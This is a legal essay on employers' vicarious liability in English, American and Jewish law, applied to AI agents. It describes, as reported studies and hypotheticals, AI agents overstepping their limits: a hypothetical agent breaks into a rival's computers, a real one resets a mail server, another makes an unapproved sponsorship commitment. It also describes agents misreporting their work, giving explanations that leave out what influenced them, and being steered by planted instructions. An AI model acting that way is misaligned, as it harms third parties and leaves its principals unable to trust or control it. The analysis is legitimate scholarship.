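English judges long used a formula from John Salmond's 1907 textbook, under which an employer answered for acts it had authorised and for unauthorised ways of doing them. The formula easily covers a lorry driver who speeds, since he is doing authorised work badly, but it fits much less easily when an employee sexually abuses a child he is supposed to look after. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had abused boys in his care. The House of Lords asked instead whether his wrongs were so closely connected with his employment that it would be fair to hold the school liable, and found that they were. Lord Millett observed that the warden had done more than take advantage of an opportunity, because the school had entrusted him with its own duty of care to the boys he assaulted.

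The courts then widened the test. In *Mohamud v Wm Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), a man at a supermarket petrol station asked whether the staff could print documents from a USB stick. An attendant abused him, ordered him to leave, followed him to his car and beat him. The Supreme Court held the supermarket liable.

Four years later, the same company was back before the UK Supreme Court in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, bore a grudge after a disciplinary warning. His managers asked him to send the payroll data of the whole workforce to the company's outside auditors. He did, but he also kept a copy, which he later posted online and sent to three newspapers. Some of his colleagues sued the company. They won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity to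 leak the data, but opportunity alone is not enough to make an employer liable. His task was to send the file to the auditors and nobody else, and he leaked it to pursue a vendetta against his employer.

It is hard to see why beating up a customer counts as doing the employer's business when publishing the employer's file does not. The court reasoned that the attendant had purported to act for the supermarket throughout, since he was ordering the customer off the premises and telling him never to return, while Skelton had purported to act only for himself. This difference is real, but it means that a victim's chance of recovering from the employer can depend on what the employee said while committing the wrong.

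Burrows restated the law in *BXB*. A court considers first whether the relationship was one of employment or something like it, and then whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that it can fairly be regarded as done in the course of that work. In *BXB*, an elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses had raped a member of his congregation in his own home. Although he was unpaid, his role was enough like a job, because the organisation appointed him, could remove him and gave him work that served its aims. But he was not acting as an elder at the time. The woman had gone to talk to him because he was a close friend in distress. She would have ended the friendship long before if he had not been an elder, but Burrows held that this causal link was not enough to meet the second test.

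In 2026 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the Bahamas and some other Commonwealth countries, applied this test with a different outcome in *The Estate of Claudia Edwards Bethel v Attorney General of The Bahamas* (Burrows and Yip, 2026). A senior immigration officer got permission to take a detained woman out of a detention centre to check her address. He led his superior to believe that a female officer would come too. After a series of stops he took the woman to his home, kept her there overnight and raped her twice. The trial judge held that he had abandoned his duties and was on a frolic of his own.

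The Privy Council disagreed. As 39 Essex Chambers' *Vicarious Liability Continues to Attract Judicial Commentary at the Highest Level* (2026) explains, the officer purported throughout to be using his official power to detain her, and she thought she was still under arrest. He had no other relationship with her. He also owed her a duty to keep her safe, which the rape directly breached. Few of these employers would be liable under the purpose test in the American Restatement, because the warden and the immigration officer meant to serve only themselves.

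The case is easier if a human researcher breaks into the rival's computers to give her employer's client a better forecast. She means to serve the business, and finding out prices is her job, so the research company would very probably be liable in both countries even if its handbook forbids hacking. If she copies the file to sell it for her own profit, her case looks much more like Skelton's.

### Contractors

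None of this makes the retailer liable, because the researcher works for another firm. English judges have relaxed the definition of employment to cover elders, lay members of a Catholic teaching institute and prisoners who work in the prison kitchen, but not independent contractors. In *Various Claimants v Barclays Bank* (2020), job applicants, many of them teenagers, alleged that the doctor who examined them for the bank had sexually assaulted them. The bank had made the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor had his own practice, worked from his own house and charged a fee for each report.

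The Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Burger v Risk Solutions* in June 2026. Two bouncers outside a Wetherspoon pub restrained a customer so roughly that they dislocated his hip. They worked for a security firm hired by the pub company. 39 Essex Chambers reports that the trial judge had held the pub company liable because the head doorman in effect reported to the pub's manager. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. The firm was a true independent contractor, and the pub company could be liable for the firm's staff only if control of and responsibility for them had in substance passed to it.

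The security firm had gone into liquidation, and the customer lost his claim against the other company, which was still in business. His case illustrates the main objection to the exception for contractors, which is that a business can choose, through its contracts, whether to answer for the people who do its work. The usual defence is that a contractor runs its own enterprise and should bear the risks, which is reasonable if the contractor has assets or insurance.

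### Wrongs that the principal ordered

The exception for contractors does not protect a principal who ordered the wrong, because the victim can rely on actual authority instead of respondeat superior. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent acts with actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wishes him to act as he does. Section 7.04 of the Restatement makes the principal liable for torts within that authority, whether the agent is an employee, a contractor or a friend doing a favour.

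The definition depends on what the agent reasonably understands, so an order need not be explicit. A manager who tells an investigator to get a rival's price file by Friday and never to mention how he got it may well have authorised a break-in, whereas a request for a forecast based on public information does not authorise one.

Common lawyers justify this liability with the maxim that whoever does a thing through another does it himself, which is nearly the same as the Talmudic maxim that a person's agent is as himself. The two traditions also agree that an agent should refuse to do wrong. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions, so an investigator who refuses to break into a computer has not breached his duty to the principal. But if the agent does the wrong anyway, the Talmud treats his failure to refuse as the reason the sender is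 not liable, while the common law treats it as a reason to hold the agent liable along with the sender.

The disagreement is narrower when nobody ordered the wrong. In the Talmudic case of the consecrated meat, an agent who offers each guest a second piece is himself liable for that piece, because he went beyond his errand. Many common lawyers share the intuition behind this result. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, the most famous critic of respondeat superior, thought it contrary to common sense to make one man pay for another's wrong. But he made an exception, which Geistfeld quotes, for a defendant who had induced the wrongdoer to act. So Holmes would have freed the careful employer from liability but not the person who ordered the wrong, whom the Talmudic rule exempts.

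### Why the employer should pay

Holding a careful employer liable for a wrong it did not order requires justification. In 2012 Lord Phillips gave five reasons: the employer is more likely to have money or insurance, the employee was acting on its behalf, the work was part of its business, the employer created the risk by assigning the work, and it had some control over the employee. In 2016 Lord Reed gave little weight to the reasons about money and control.

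The oldest argument for employer liability is that an employer controls its staff, since it can choose, train, watch and dismiss them. Geistfeld replies that an employer controls the work it has authorised, whereas the liability is for something it did not authorise. The power to dismiss cannot explain the liability either, since a customer can also dismiss a contractor. In many skilled jobs the employer has little control, as when a hospital manager cannot tell a surgeon where to cut. Control helps to decide which workers count as employees, but it does not explain why an employer should pay when it used its control well.

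Another reason for employer liability is that employers can spread losses. Douglas (1929), a law professor who later sat on the US Supreme Court, described judgments against employers as "cost items" that managers must pay and will try to absorb. A loss of $100,000 might bankrupt a pedestrian, while a company with 100,000 customers can recover it by charging each of them a dollar more. But this argument would also make the company pay for blameless accidents, since it could spread their cost just as easily, and few people think it must pay for those. The argument also fails when the employer is a plumber with one apprentice and the victim is an insured bank. In *BXB* the UK Supreme Court refused to treat the organisation's greater ability to pay as a reason to extend liability.

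Arguments from fairness are stronger. Reed thought it just that an enterprise which benefits from people's work should bear the cost of the wrongs they commit in doing it, and Burrows called this the core idea of the doctrine. The victim did not choose the employee and had no chance to ask whether he was careful or solvent. The employer, by contrast, decides that the work will be done and can set its price to include the cost of the harm. This answers the objection that customers, suppliers and the employee himself also benefit from the work but are not made to pay for the harm.

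A further argument applies only to organisations, since a company must act through people. Daniel Harris, whom Geistfeld quotes, imagines a law under which companies answered only for torts they had authorised. Each company would order its staff to behave well and treat every lapse as unauthorised. It would then be liable only for what it "officially meant to do", while a human being would be liable for what he did. Harris's point is convincing, and it explains why respondeat superior grew more important as businesses became larger, but it gives much less support to making a householder pay for a gardener's carelessness.

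### A precaution worth taking

An example illustrates the argument from deterrence. Suppose a job carries a 10% chance of causing a stranger $100,000 in harm, and a $3,000 precaution would cut that chance to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it would reduce the expected harm from $10,000 to $5,000, which is more than it costs.

Suppose now that the agent alone is liable and that he owns $10,000, which is the most a court can take from him. He expects to lose $1,000 without the precaution (10% of $10,000) and $500 with it, so he would be spending $3,000 to save $500. The principal has no reason to pay for the precaution either, since it loses nothing when the harm occurs. Even if the two of them bargained over it, the precaution would save them only $500 between them. The other $4,500 of the benefit goes to strangers who take no part in the bargain.

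If the principal is liable for the full amount and can pay it, the precaution cuts its expected bill by $5,000, so it will buy the precaution or pay the agent to take it. An agent acting on his own would need at least $60,000 in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost, because 5% of $60,000 is $3,000. If he had the full $100,000, making him liable would deter about as well as making the principal liable. Liability gives an agent with no assets no reason to be careful, though fear of dismissal or prison might.

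A principal who omits a $3,000 measure that would avert $5,000 of expected harm is negligent, and the victim can already sue on that ground. That remedy works if a court can find out what the principal should have done, but it is hard to prove after a crash that the company's delivery schedule made drivers hurry, or that a slightly more experienced driver would have braked sooner. A company that pays for every tort within the scope of employment has a reason to look for worthwhile precautions itself, including those no court would discover.

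Liability also affects whether the job is done at all. Even with the precaution, the job costs society $8,000, with $3,000 for the precaution and $5,000 in expected harm. If the job is worth only $6,000 to the principal after its other costs, it should not go ahead. But a principal that is liable only for its own negligence will buy the precaution and do the job anyway, because it keeps the remaining $3,000 while strangers bear the expected harm.

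Friendly was sceptical about deterrence in the drydock case. He thought that if Bushey had to bear its own loss, drydock owners might put locks on their valves, which would prevent more accidents than anything shipowners could do about drunken sailors. Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm most cheaply, and compensating him in full weakens his reason to do so. Reed noted in 2017 that English judges do not rely on deterrence at all, but the economic argument for it still holds wherever the agent is too poor to pay and the principal can influence how carefully he works.

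### The Sadducees' complaint

The Mishnah (Yadayim 4:7) records what may be the oldest surviving argument about whether masters should pay for their servants' wrongs. It is among a series of complaints between two Jewish parties of the late Second Temple period: the Sadducees, who were associated with the priestly aristocracy, and the Pharisees, the forerunners of the rabbis. In *Disputes Between Pharisees and Sadducees*, Brand dates the exchanges to the first century BCE or CE.

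The Sadducees objected to a rule that made an owner liable for damage done by his ox or donkey but not by his slave. They argued from the lesser case to the greater. An owner pays for damage done by his ox even though he has no duty to see that it keeps the commandments. Since he does have that duty for his slave, he should certainly pay for damage the slave does.

The Pharisees answered that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. They argued that if a master angered a male or female slave ("if I were to anger either of them", in the translation by Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*) and the slave burned another person's stack of grain, the master would have to pay. The Talmud repeats the point in Bava Kamma 4a, where the fear is that a resentful slave could cost his master a fortune every day. The text gives no reply from the Sadducees, but it comes from the Pharisees'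 heirs, who let their own side speak last.

The Sadducees' argument resembles the modern one from control, that someone responsible for another person's conduct in general should also be responsible when that conduct does damage. The Pharisees reply that the slave's understanding makes the deed his own, which fits the later rule about competent agents. They also make a separate argument about incentives. A slave, unlike an ox, can know that his master will have to pay, so liability would let him hurt his master by deliberately causing damage.

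The slave who burns a stranger's grain because his master has angered him is much like Skelton, who exposed his colleagues' data because his employer had disciplined him. The trial judge who held Morrisons liable was uneasy that his ruling helped Skelton do the harm he intended. The Supreme Court solved this problem by putting personal vendettas outside the scope of employment, without abolishing the employer's liability for everything else. The Pharisees' worry therefore justifies an exception for spite, but it is a poor argument for exempting a master whose slave carelessly drives a cart into someone's stall, because the careless slave is not trying to ruin anyone.

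The worry is also weaker for modern employees than it was for slaves. An employee who burns down a neighbour's warehouse to hurt his employer loses his job and wages and may go to prison, as Skelton did, and the employer may be insured. A slave had no wages to lose and nothing for the victim to take, and he had far better reasons for revenge. Roman law dealt with the danger by capping the master's loss at the slave's value. If the slave had done damage without his master's knowledge, the master could hand him over instead of paying.

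The Pharisees' reply is a stronger objection to the kind of liability that Friendly and Traynor favoured. If an employer must pay for a thrown hammer just because the quarrel arose at work, an angry employee can choose an expensive target. A court that follows Friendly and Traynor would need some rule for employees who cause damage in order to make the employer pay.

### Employers in Jewish law today

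The Pharisees' view prevailed, and Jewish law has no general equivalent of respondeat superior. An employee who carelessly damages a stranger's car must pay for it himself, and his employer is not liable merely for employing him. The rabbis had a maxim that a labourer's hand is like his employer's hand, but they used it to decide who owns something the labourer finds at work, and it did not become a rule about damage.

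An employer can still be liable for breaking a duty of his own. A craftsman who takes in a customer's goods has the duties of a keeper, even after he gives the goods to an assistant. If a mechanic carelessly ruins a car left with the garage, the garage's proprietor is liable to the car's owner. A stranger whose car the mechanic hits on a test drive has no such claim against the proprietor, because the proprietor never undertook to look after that car.

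Modern rabbinical courts can go further. They usually decide commercial disputes as arbitrators, so the parties can agree on the rules. The Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court based in New York, states in its published rules that it will apply the parties' choice of law and the common commercial practices they have accepted, as far as Jewish law permits. If a shop and a delivery firm both take it for granted that the firm pays for its drivers' mistakes, the court can hold the firm to that. Custom is a weaker basis for liability between strangers, because it is harder to say that a pedestrian and the firm whose van hit him had both accepted a practice.

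State law is the more promising route for the pedestrian. Samuel, a third-century Babylonian scholar, taught that the law of the kingdom is law, and authorities have argued ever since about how far this applies to private disputes. Isserles accepted state laws that benefit a country's inhabitants, though he warned against letting them replace Jewish law. HaKohen was more reluctant to apply a state law that contradicts Jewish law when both parties are Jews. A rabbinical court following Isserles could well accept a statute on employers' liability, such as Israel's Civil Wrongs Ordinance, which makes employers liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work. Rabbinical arbitrators publish few of their awards, so it is hard to tell how often they order an employer to pay on this basis.

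## What an AI agent is in law: hand, animal or agent

The rules on senders and employers were made for human messengers and workers. Lawyers and rabbis have mostly argued by analogy when applying these rules to AI agents, comparing the agents to tools, courtyards, donkeys, servants and golems. The choice of analogy affects who bears the loss. Suppose the retailer asks for a lawful forecast and the research company's agent breaks into the rival's computers on its own initiative. The rival could recover all of its $400,000 loss, half of it or nothing, depending on which analogy the court accepts.

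### A tool of the person who uses it

The American Law Institute took the most cautious position in its 2006 Restatement, in comment e to section 1.04. It said that only a person can be a principal or an agent, because only a person can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. It therefore excluded animals and objects, and treated a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same consequences as if any other instrumentality had malfunctioned. The Institute qualified its view of programs with the words "at present". Kolt points out that it cited only one article in support and none of the earlier opposing scholarship.

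Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend this position with one of the Institute's illustrations. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a local shop and pays for the beer later. The dog is not his agent, but he owes the shop because he bought the beer through the dog. Seng and Tan think the same reasoning covers software, so nobody needs to call it an agent to bind its user.

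Treating an AI agent as a tool works well for contracts, since a person who sets up a machine to place orders has agreed in advance to the orders it places. It resolves less in tort, because people are not automatically liable for all the harm their tools do. If the brakes of a well-maintained car fail without warning, the driver is usually not negligent, and an injured pedestrian has to seek compensation from the manufacturer. Calling the research company's agent a tool stops the company from shifting the blame to the software, but the rival would still have to prove that the company was careless or that the developer sold a defective product.

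Seng and Tan also argue that software has no real autonomy, because people set its measure of success. They give two examples of behaviour that looked independent. A simple software bug made the first Ariane 5 rocket veer off course 37 seconds after launch, and its destruction cost about $370 million. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. The examples prove that surprising behaviour can come from human programming. But no person chose AlphaGo's move, and the law of agency is largely about who answers for choices that the principal did not make.

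Their argument also depends on classing all current software as "Weak AI", which cannot handle a wide range of new tasks. That is a poor description of today's AI agents. Their objections to making software a legal person hold up better. Software has no assets to seize and no body to imprison. One AI agent may also consist of several programs, so a court might struggle to identify the defendant.

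Some reformers would supply the missing assets. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a legal status for autonomous robots, with registration and compulsory insurance. The legal scholar Emad Dahiyat has suggested that businesses run their AI agents through companies, which can own property and appear in court. Dahiyat's proposal would help the rival if the law made each company hold enough money or insurance. Otherwise the research company could run its agent through a company with no assets and leave the rival to sue that company.

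### Courtyards, golems and the long hand

Nevins reaches a similar position from the Talmudic case of the stolen animal in the yard. Ravina held the owner liable because the yard is not subject to the obligation, while Rav Sama held him liable because the yard has no choice. Nevins finds that machines have neither obligation nor choice. He writes that whipping a driverless car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Liability therefore stays with the person who appointed the machine. He leaves open whether that is the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user, and expects some form of shared liability.

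In 2019, Nevins described machines that mostly followed predetermined rules and could not refuse an order within their operating limits. Current AI models do decline some requests. If declining counts as a choice, Rav Sama's test no longer makes the sender liable, and Nevins's conclusion depends on Ravina's test alone. Moses Isserles also followed Ravina, so the conclusion still has good authority, but it is less secure than when both tests supported it.

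latinum asks whether an AI agent is a messenger or a "long hand". A messenger needs enough understanding to grasp what the sender wants and adapt to circumstances. He must also be able to refuse a wrongful order in a way that others can recognise as a moral choice. latinum thinks that present AI systems cannot do this, so their acts belong wholly to the people who operate them, however little those people supervise. The essayist is designing a service for AI agents and offers this as a cautious working rule until courts decide.

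A June 2026 essay in Public Discourse instead compares an AI agent to a golem, a figure that a person makes and brings to life. In the Talmud, Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. The essayist concludes that a thing that cannot answer for itself bears no responsibility, so whoever sends it out must answer for everything it does, intended or not. He relies on the maxim in the law of damage that a man's fire is his arrow. He adds that the sender stops being responsible only if a competent adult, who could have refused, carries the fire.

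Holding the people behind a machine responsible for it is sensible, but the Jewish sources support these writers less than they suppose. The child sent with a burning coal is a case between the yard and the competent adult. The child is not subject to the obligation and is not to blame, yet a human court does not hold the sender liable. If an AI agent is like that child, the rival cannot sue anyone.

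Nevins quotes this ruling only in a Hebrew footnote, as part of a passage on the competent adult. In his main text he uses the Mekhilta's rule that an owner who leaves his sheep with a child pays for what they eat. But the child in that case is only a bad guard, and the sheep do the damage. An AI agent that breaks into a computer corresponds to the sheep, so the rule supports comparing the AI to an animal and has little bearing on agents without understanding.

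A more awkward problem for the golem essay is that Rabbi Yohanan, who compared fire to an arrow, also exempted a sender who gave a deaf-mute a burning flame. Maimonides would be better support for the essay, because he made the sender of a flame pay, though he exempted the sender of a coal. An AI agent with a web browser and stored passwords is arguably more like a flame than a coal, since it can do damage without anyone making it more dangerous first.

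The rabbis also disagree about what a golem is. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, collects their views. The sixteenth-century mystic Moses Cordovero thought Rava's creation had only the life of an animal, and Jacob Emden, in the eighteenth century, compared it to a dog trained to run errands. Zadok of Lublin thought it had the status of a non-Jewish human being. Gershon Henoch Leiner believed that a perfectly righteous person could make a real man. The golem essayist relies on Tzvi Ashkenazi, who ruled that a golem cannot be one of the ten men needed for communal prayer. Yet on Grossman's reading, Ashkenazi seems to have assumed that it was human and considered whether it might even be a Jew. These arguments about souls and ritual status do not establish who pays for damage a golem causes. If Emden was right, the natural place to look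 is the law of animals, which often limits what the owner owes.

latinum's claim that Jewish and English law agree also goes too far. English law would convict a man who orders a small child to burn down a barn, but the Tosafists and the Ritva disagree about whether he even has to pay. The image of the hand hides this disagreement because a hand makes no choices, whereas a child makes choices without being responsible for them.

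Nevins has another precedent that fits some AI agents better. On the Sabbath a person may walk only a limited distance, but can extend the limit by placing food at a chosen spot beforehand. The Talmud allows an elephant or a monkey to carry the food if the sender watches and a competent person receives it. Later authorities called such carrying the "act of a monkey" and used the idea to let couriers transport bills of divorce. The carrier has no legal standing and needs none, because a qualified person is at each end. This precedent suits software that delivers a document unchanged, but is much less suitable for software that decides what to deliver and how to get it.

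### Donkeys, oxen and driverless cars

Nevins summarises a 2018 study of driverless cars by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, in the journal *Techumin*. The rabbis began with a ruling by Abraham Isaiah Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century authority, that someone who starts a car or a motor plough is liable for what it does even after he takes his hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka thought a driverless car was different because it steers, brakes and changes its route without the passenger's input.

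The distinction comes from Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, who was explaining the Sabbath laws. An animal pulling a plough is under a yoke and does what the ploughman makes it do, so it is like a tool in a craftsman's hands. A donkey carrying a load walks of its own accord, although it pays some attention to its driver. The driverless car resembles the donkey, which suggests that the passenger has not personally done the damage.

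Sprung and Malka added an argument from the law of murder. A man who ties up a victim in the path of water and releases the water has killed him. If the water reaches the victim only by an indirect course, it counts as a "second force" and the man is not convicted of murder. They also compared road users to two runners who collide in a park, where each has a right to run and knows the risk. They concluded that people who use driverless cars should not pay for freak accidents or for failures they could not have anticipated.

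The owner of a car might still owe something, as the owner of an animal does. Nevins suggests that this would be partial payment, but the Talmudic rules are more specific. When an ox with no record of goring gores another animal, its owner pays half the damage, up to the value of the ox. After three gorings, the owner has been warned and pays in full. He also pays in full, even the first time, if the ox eats or tramples crops in someone else's field, because animals routinely do that. Half payment therefore applies only to unusual behaviour.

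If a court treated the break-in as a first goring, the research company would owe the rival $200,000, or the value of its agent if that is lower. A copy of a program may be worth very little, so the rival might recover almost nothing. After three similar break-ins, the company would owe the full $400,000. It is unclear whether break-ins by other copies of the same AI model should count toward the three. Each ox has its own temperament, but copies of a model share the same tendencies, so it would be reasonable to count a break-in by one copy as a warning about the others.

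Nevins mentions the accepted view that half payment is a fine, and that in Talmudic law a person who admits to conduct that carries a fine does not have to pay it. An owner who reported the accident might therefore owe nothing. This would encourage companies to disclose what their AI agents do, but at the victim's expense.

The comparison with animals is useful because it allows for behaviour that nobody planned and makes an operator's liability depend on what the operator has had a chance to learn. But an ox does not gore to carry out a task it was given. The research company's agent broke in while trying to find out prices for the company, and the law of the ox has no way to take that into account. Sprung and Malka's leniency towards passengers is also hard to extend to businesses, because a company decides which passwords and websites its agent can reach, while a passenger can do little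 about how a car drives.

### A servant who cannot pay

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares AI systems to servants who are "judgment-proof", meaning that they have nothing worth suing for. The human principal pays in the servant's place, without proof of fault, as under respondeat superior. Lior admits that there is "something inherently false about this analogy", since software is not really a servant, but she uses it to apply strict liability to AI accidents. The victim can do little to protect herself against someone else's machine, while the principal can train it, insure against its mistakes and decide how much to use it.

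Lior would decide case by case, treating whoever was best able to supervise and direct the system as the principal. In one of her examples, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre runs over a small child. If the shopping centre owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it, the centre is the principal. The designer is a principal too if it knew about the fault and failed to update the software. If there are several principals, the victim can recover full damages from any of them. A hacker who takes control of the system becomes the principal for that occasion. Hackers are usually hard to find, so Lior would then hold the designer or manufacturer liable rather than the owner, who can do little to prevent hacking.

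On this approach the research company would have to pay the rival, perhaps together with the developer of its agent. If a stranger had deceived the agent with a planted text, the developer would be the more likely defendant. But no company can be sure in advance whether it is the principal, which makes insurance harder to arrange. A trial about who could best have controlled the system may also look much like the negligence trial that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

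Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that software could itself be an agent in law. They thought that software making a contract, like a human agent, has authority to make decisions that the principal might have made differently. A child can bind a parent to a contract without being able to bind herself, so software might bind its user without being a full legal person. Seng and Tan reply that the child must at least understand the task and consent to it.

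Other scholars also argue from function. Kolt quotes John Fischer, who wrote that the law should treat a computer and a human agent alike if a principal uses them in the same way. Matthew Scherer observes that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to disobey. Kolt suggests that one could reconcile the two camps by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as AI agents become more autonomous.

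But making software a legal agent could leave victims worse off. A principal is generally not bound by what an agent does outside its authority. The victim can then sue a human agent, but that doesn't help when the agent is software. Seng and Tan report that some supporters of the idea see an advantage in users escaping liability for unplanned behaviour. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful just where AI's autonomy causes the most trouble. Lior avoids this problem because an employer's liability for a servant extends to acts the employer never authorised.

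Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI systems do not have intentions as people do. Because much of the law depends on what a wrongdoer intended, a company could escape liability by giving a person's work to a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the program's conduct by objective standards. A court could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The people who design, deploy and use the program would bear the consequences.

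The rival therefore doesn't have to prove what the research company's agent knew or wanted. A court can ask what a reasonable researcher would have done on finding a competitor's password, and a reasonable researcher clearly would not have used it. This is better than asking about the program's state of mind, but the court must still decide which of the people behind the program should pay.

### Doubts about using agency law at all

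Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object to comparing AI agents to legal agents. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the software around it and the user who types the request. The user cannot see or change most of what the others have done. Outsiders can also influence the agent by planting instructions in documents it reads.

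Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot perform the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that a human agent owes. They cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, an AI agent told a researcher it had deleted names that were still in its working context. A second agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. A stranger gained administrator access to a third by copying its owner's display name. Human agents mostly behave because they could lose their money, reputation or freedom, but the threat of a lawsuit does not deter software.

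These failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with one's savings, but they matter less to the rival, because an agent owes the four duties to its principal and not to strangers. A van driver who steals from his employer has broken his duty of loyalty, but the employer still pays if the driver carelessly hits a pedestrian on his round. The objection about the number of parties is more serious, since the rival has to work out whom to sue and the defendants hold the evidence. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, and rules that put the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence. They also keep the basic idea of respondeat superior, that liability should fall on the party best placed to manage the risk.

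Kolt avoids much of this criticism by using agency law only as an "analytic lens". He accepts that AI agents are apparently not agents at common law, but uses the law's concepts to identify likely problems. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, misjudge how much authority it has, serve someone else's interests or hand the work to another agent. Kolt finds that the methods principals usually use to deal with such problems may fail. Financial rewards may not change how software behaves, people may be unable to monitor thousands of rapid actions, and it is unclear how anyone could fine a program. He therefore wants better ways to see what AI agents are doing, and rules that divide liability among the people who build and use them.

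Kolt also departs from agency law where it suits AI badly. A human agent must be loyal to the principal, but Kolt thinks AI agents should serve wider social interests too, because their use affects many other people. In the retailer's case, his approach is useful for examining what a request for "the best available forecast" allowed the agents to do. It is not meant as a rule for deciding in court who owes the $400,000.

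### Whether software can go on a frolic

Under respondeat superior, an employer is not liable when an employee is on a frolic of his own. Lior thinks this exception would almost never apply to AI. A human employee has a private life in which he answers for himself, whereas an AI system is at work whenever it is switched on. It has no interests of its own, and the danger is that it will pursue its task too loyally. Cheong and colleagues think the test does not carry over to AI, because courts look for human factors such as drunkenness, tiredness and personal motives.

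Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that an AI system can go on a "computational frolic", in which it substitutes a goal of its own for the user's. To decide whether this has happened, Yao would have courts examine the log of what the user asked and what the system did. If a chain of subgoals or actions connects the user's goal to the harmful step, the system was still working on the task, even if it chose a means that nobody had approved. If there is no such chain, the system was on a frolic. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for designing a product that could drift in this way.

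In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Yao does not call this a frolic, because the sponsorship was a way of getting him to Davos. Yao compares the man to someone who hires an independent contractor, setting the goal but not controlling the means. The developer or deployer may then be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Yao does call it a frolic when a companion chatbot gradually steers a vulnerable user towards self-harm, since nothing the user asked for leads there.

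The research company's agent broke in to improve the forecast, so under Yao's test it was not on a frolic. The rival's best claim would be against the research company or the developer, for letting the agent enter another firm's computers without asking anyone. If the agent had used the rival's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which has nothing to do with forecasting prices, Yao would hold its developer strictly liable.

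The comparison with a frolic is weaker than it looks, because a driver on a frolic remains liable to the people he hits. When software drifts, the doctrine releases the user, and the victim has no equivalent of the driver to sue. Yao fills the gap with product liability, but a victim could sue over a defective product whether or not the episode counted as a frolic. It is also unclear why a business that runs AI agents should escape liability when one of them drifts. If drifting is a characteristic risk of using them, the business would be liable under Judge Friendly's reasoning in the case of the drunken sailor and the drydock.

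Yao relies partly on the subgoals that an AI agent logs as it works. But Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. An agent's stated reasoning may therefore make a harmful step look more closely connected to its task than it was. Records of which files the agent opened and which systems it entered are better evidence.

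### A system that chooses its own means

These writers disagree most sharply about how responsible users remain when they stop supervising an agent. Under Nahmanides' distinction between the plough animal and the donkey, a person with less control is less responsible. Yao's comparison with a contractor leads to much the same result, though Yao would count it against users if they knowingly gave an agent broad powers. But latinum holds that an operator who steps back keeps the whole responsibility, because nobody else is there to take it.

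latinum has the better of this argument, at least for businesses. If liability fell as supervision fell, a company could save money twice by dismissing the person who checks its agent's work. The American Law Institute's definition of an employee avoids this problem, because an unused right to direct the work still counts. A company that can restrict its agent's permissions or shut it down has that kind of control even if nobody is watching.

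The comparison to a tool or a hand suits software that carries out instructions step by step, and the variant in which the retailer orders the break-in and the agent obeys. It poorly describes an AI agent that receives a lawful goal and works out for itself how to reach it. The closest Talmudic figure to such an agent is probably the older child in Joseph Haviva's account, who makes choices but is not subject to the obligation. The commentators disagree about whether the child's sender pays. Someone who wants a rabbinical court to hold the operator liable would do better to argue that the operator failed to guard something dangerous, as Maimonides held of the man who hands a child a flame.

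The servant is the most useful comparison for deciding who pays, in the limited form that Lior gives it. The AI agent itself owes nothing, and the business that runs it pays for harm it does in the course of its assigned work, even by methods the business had forbidden. A court would ask whether the break-in was a way of doing the job, which it can usually determine from the records. In the research company's case, it was. The law of the ox also helps when the victim claims that the operator ignored earlier incidents.

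The Pharisees' worry about the vengeful slave mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent, because it has no wages or freedom to feel aggrieved about. But a similar worry arises if an enemy of the research company plants a text that sends the company's agent into the rival's computers. Strict liability would then let the enemy choose how much the company has to pay.

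## What courts and lawmakers have said about "the AI did it"

No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI agent that broke into a stranger's computers, as the research company's agent did. The decisions so far mostly concern software that produced false statements or screened out job applicants. Companies in those cases have tried to disclaim responsibility for the software, with little success.

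### False answers

The usual starting point is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt flew and claimed the money, but Air Canada refused. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

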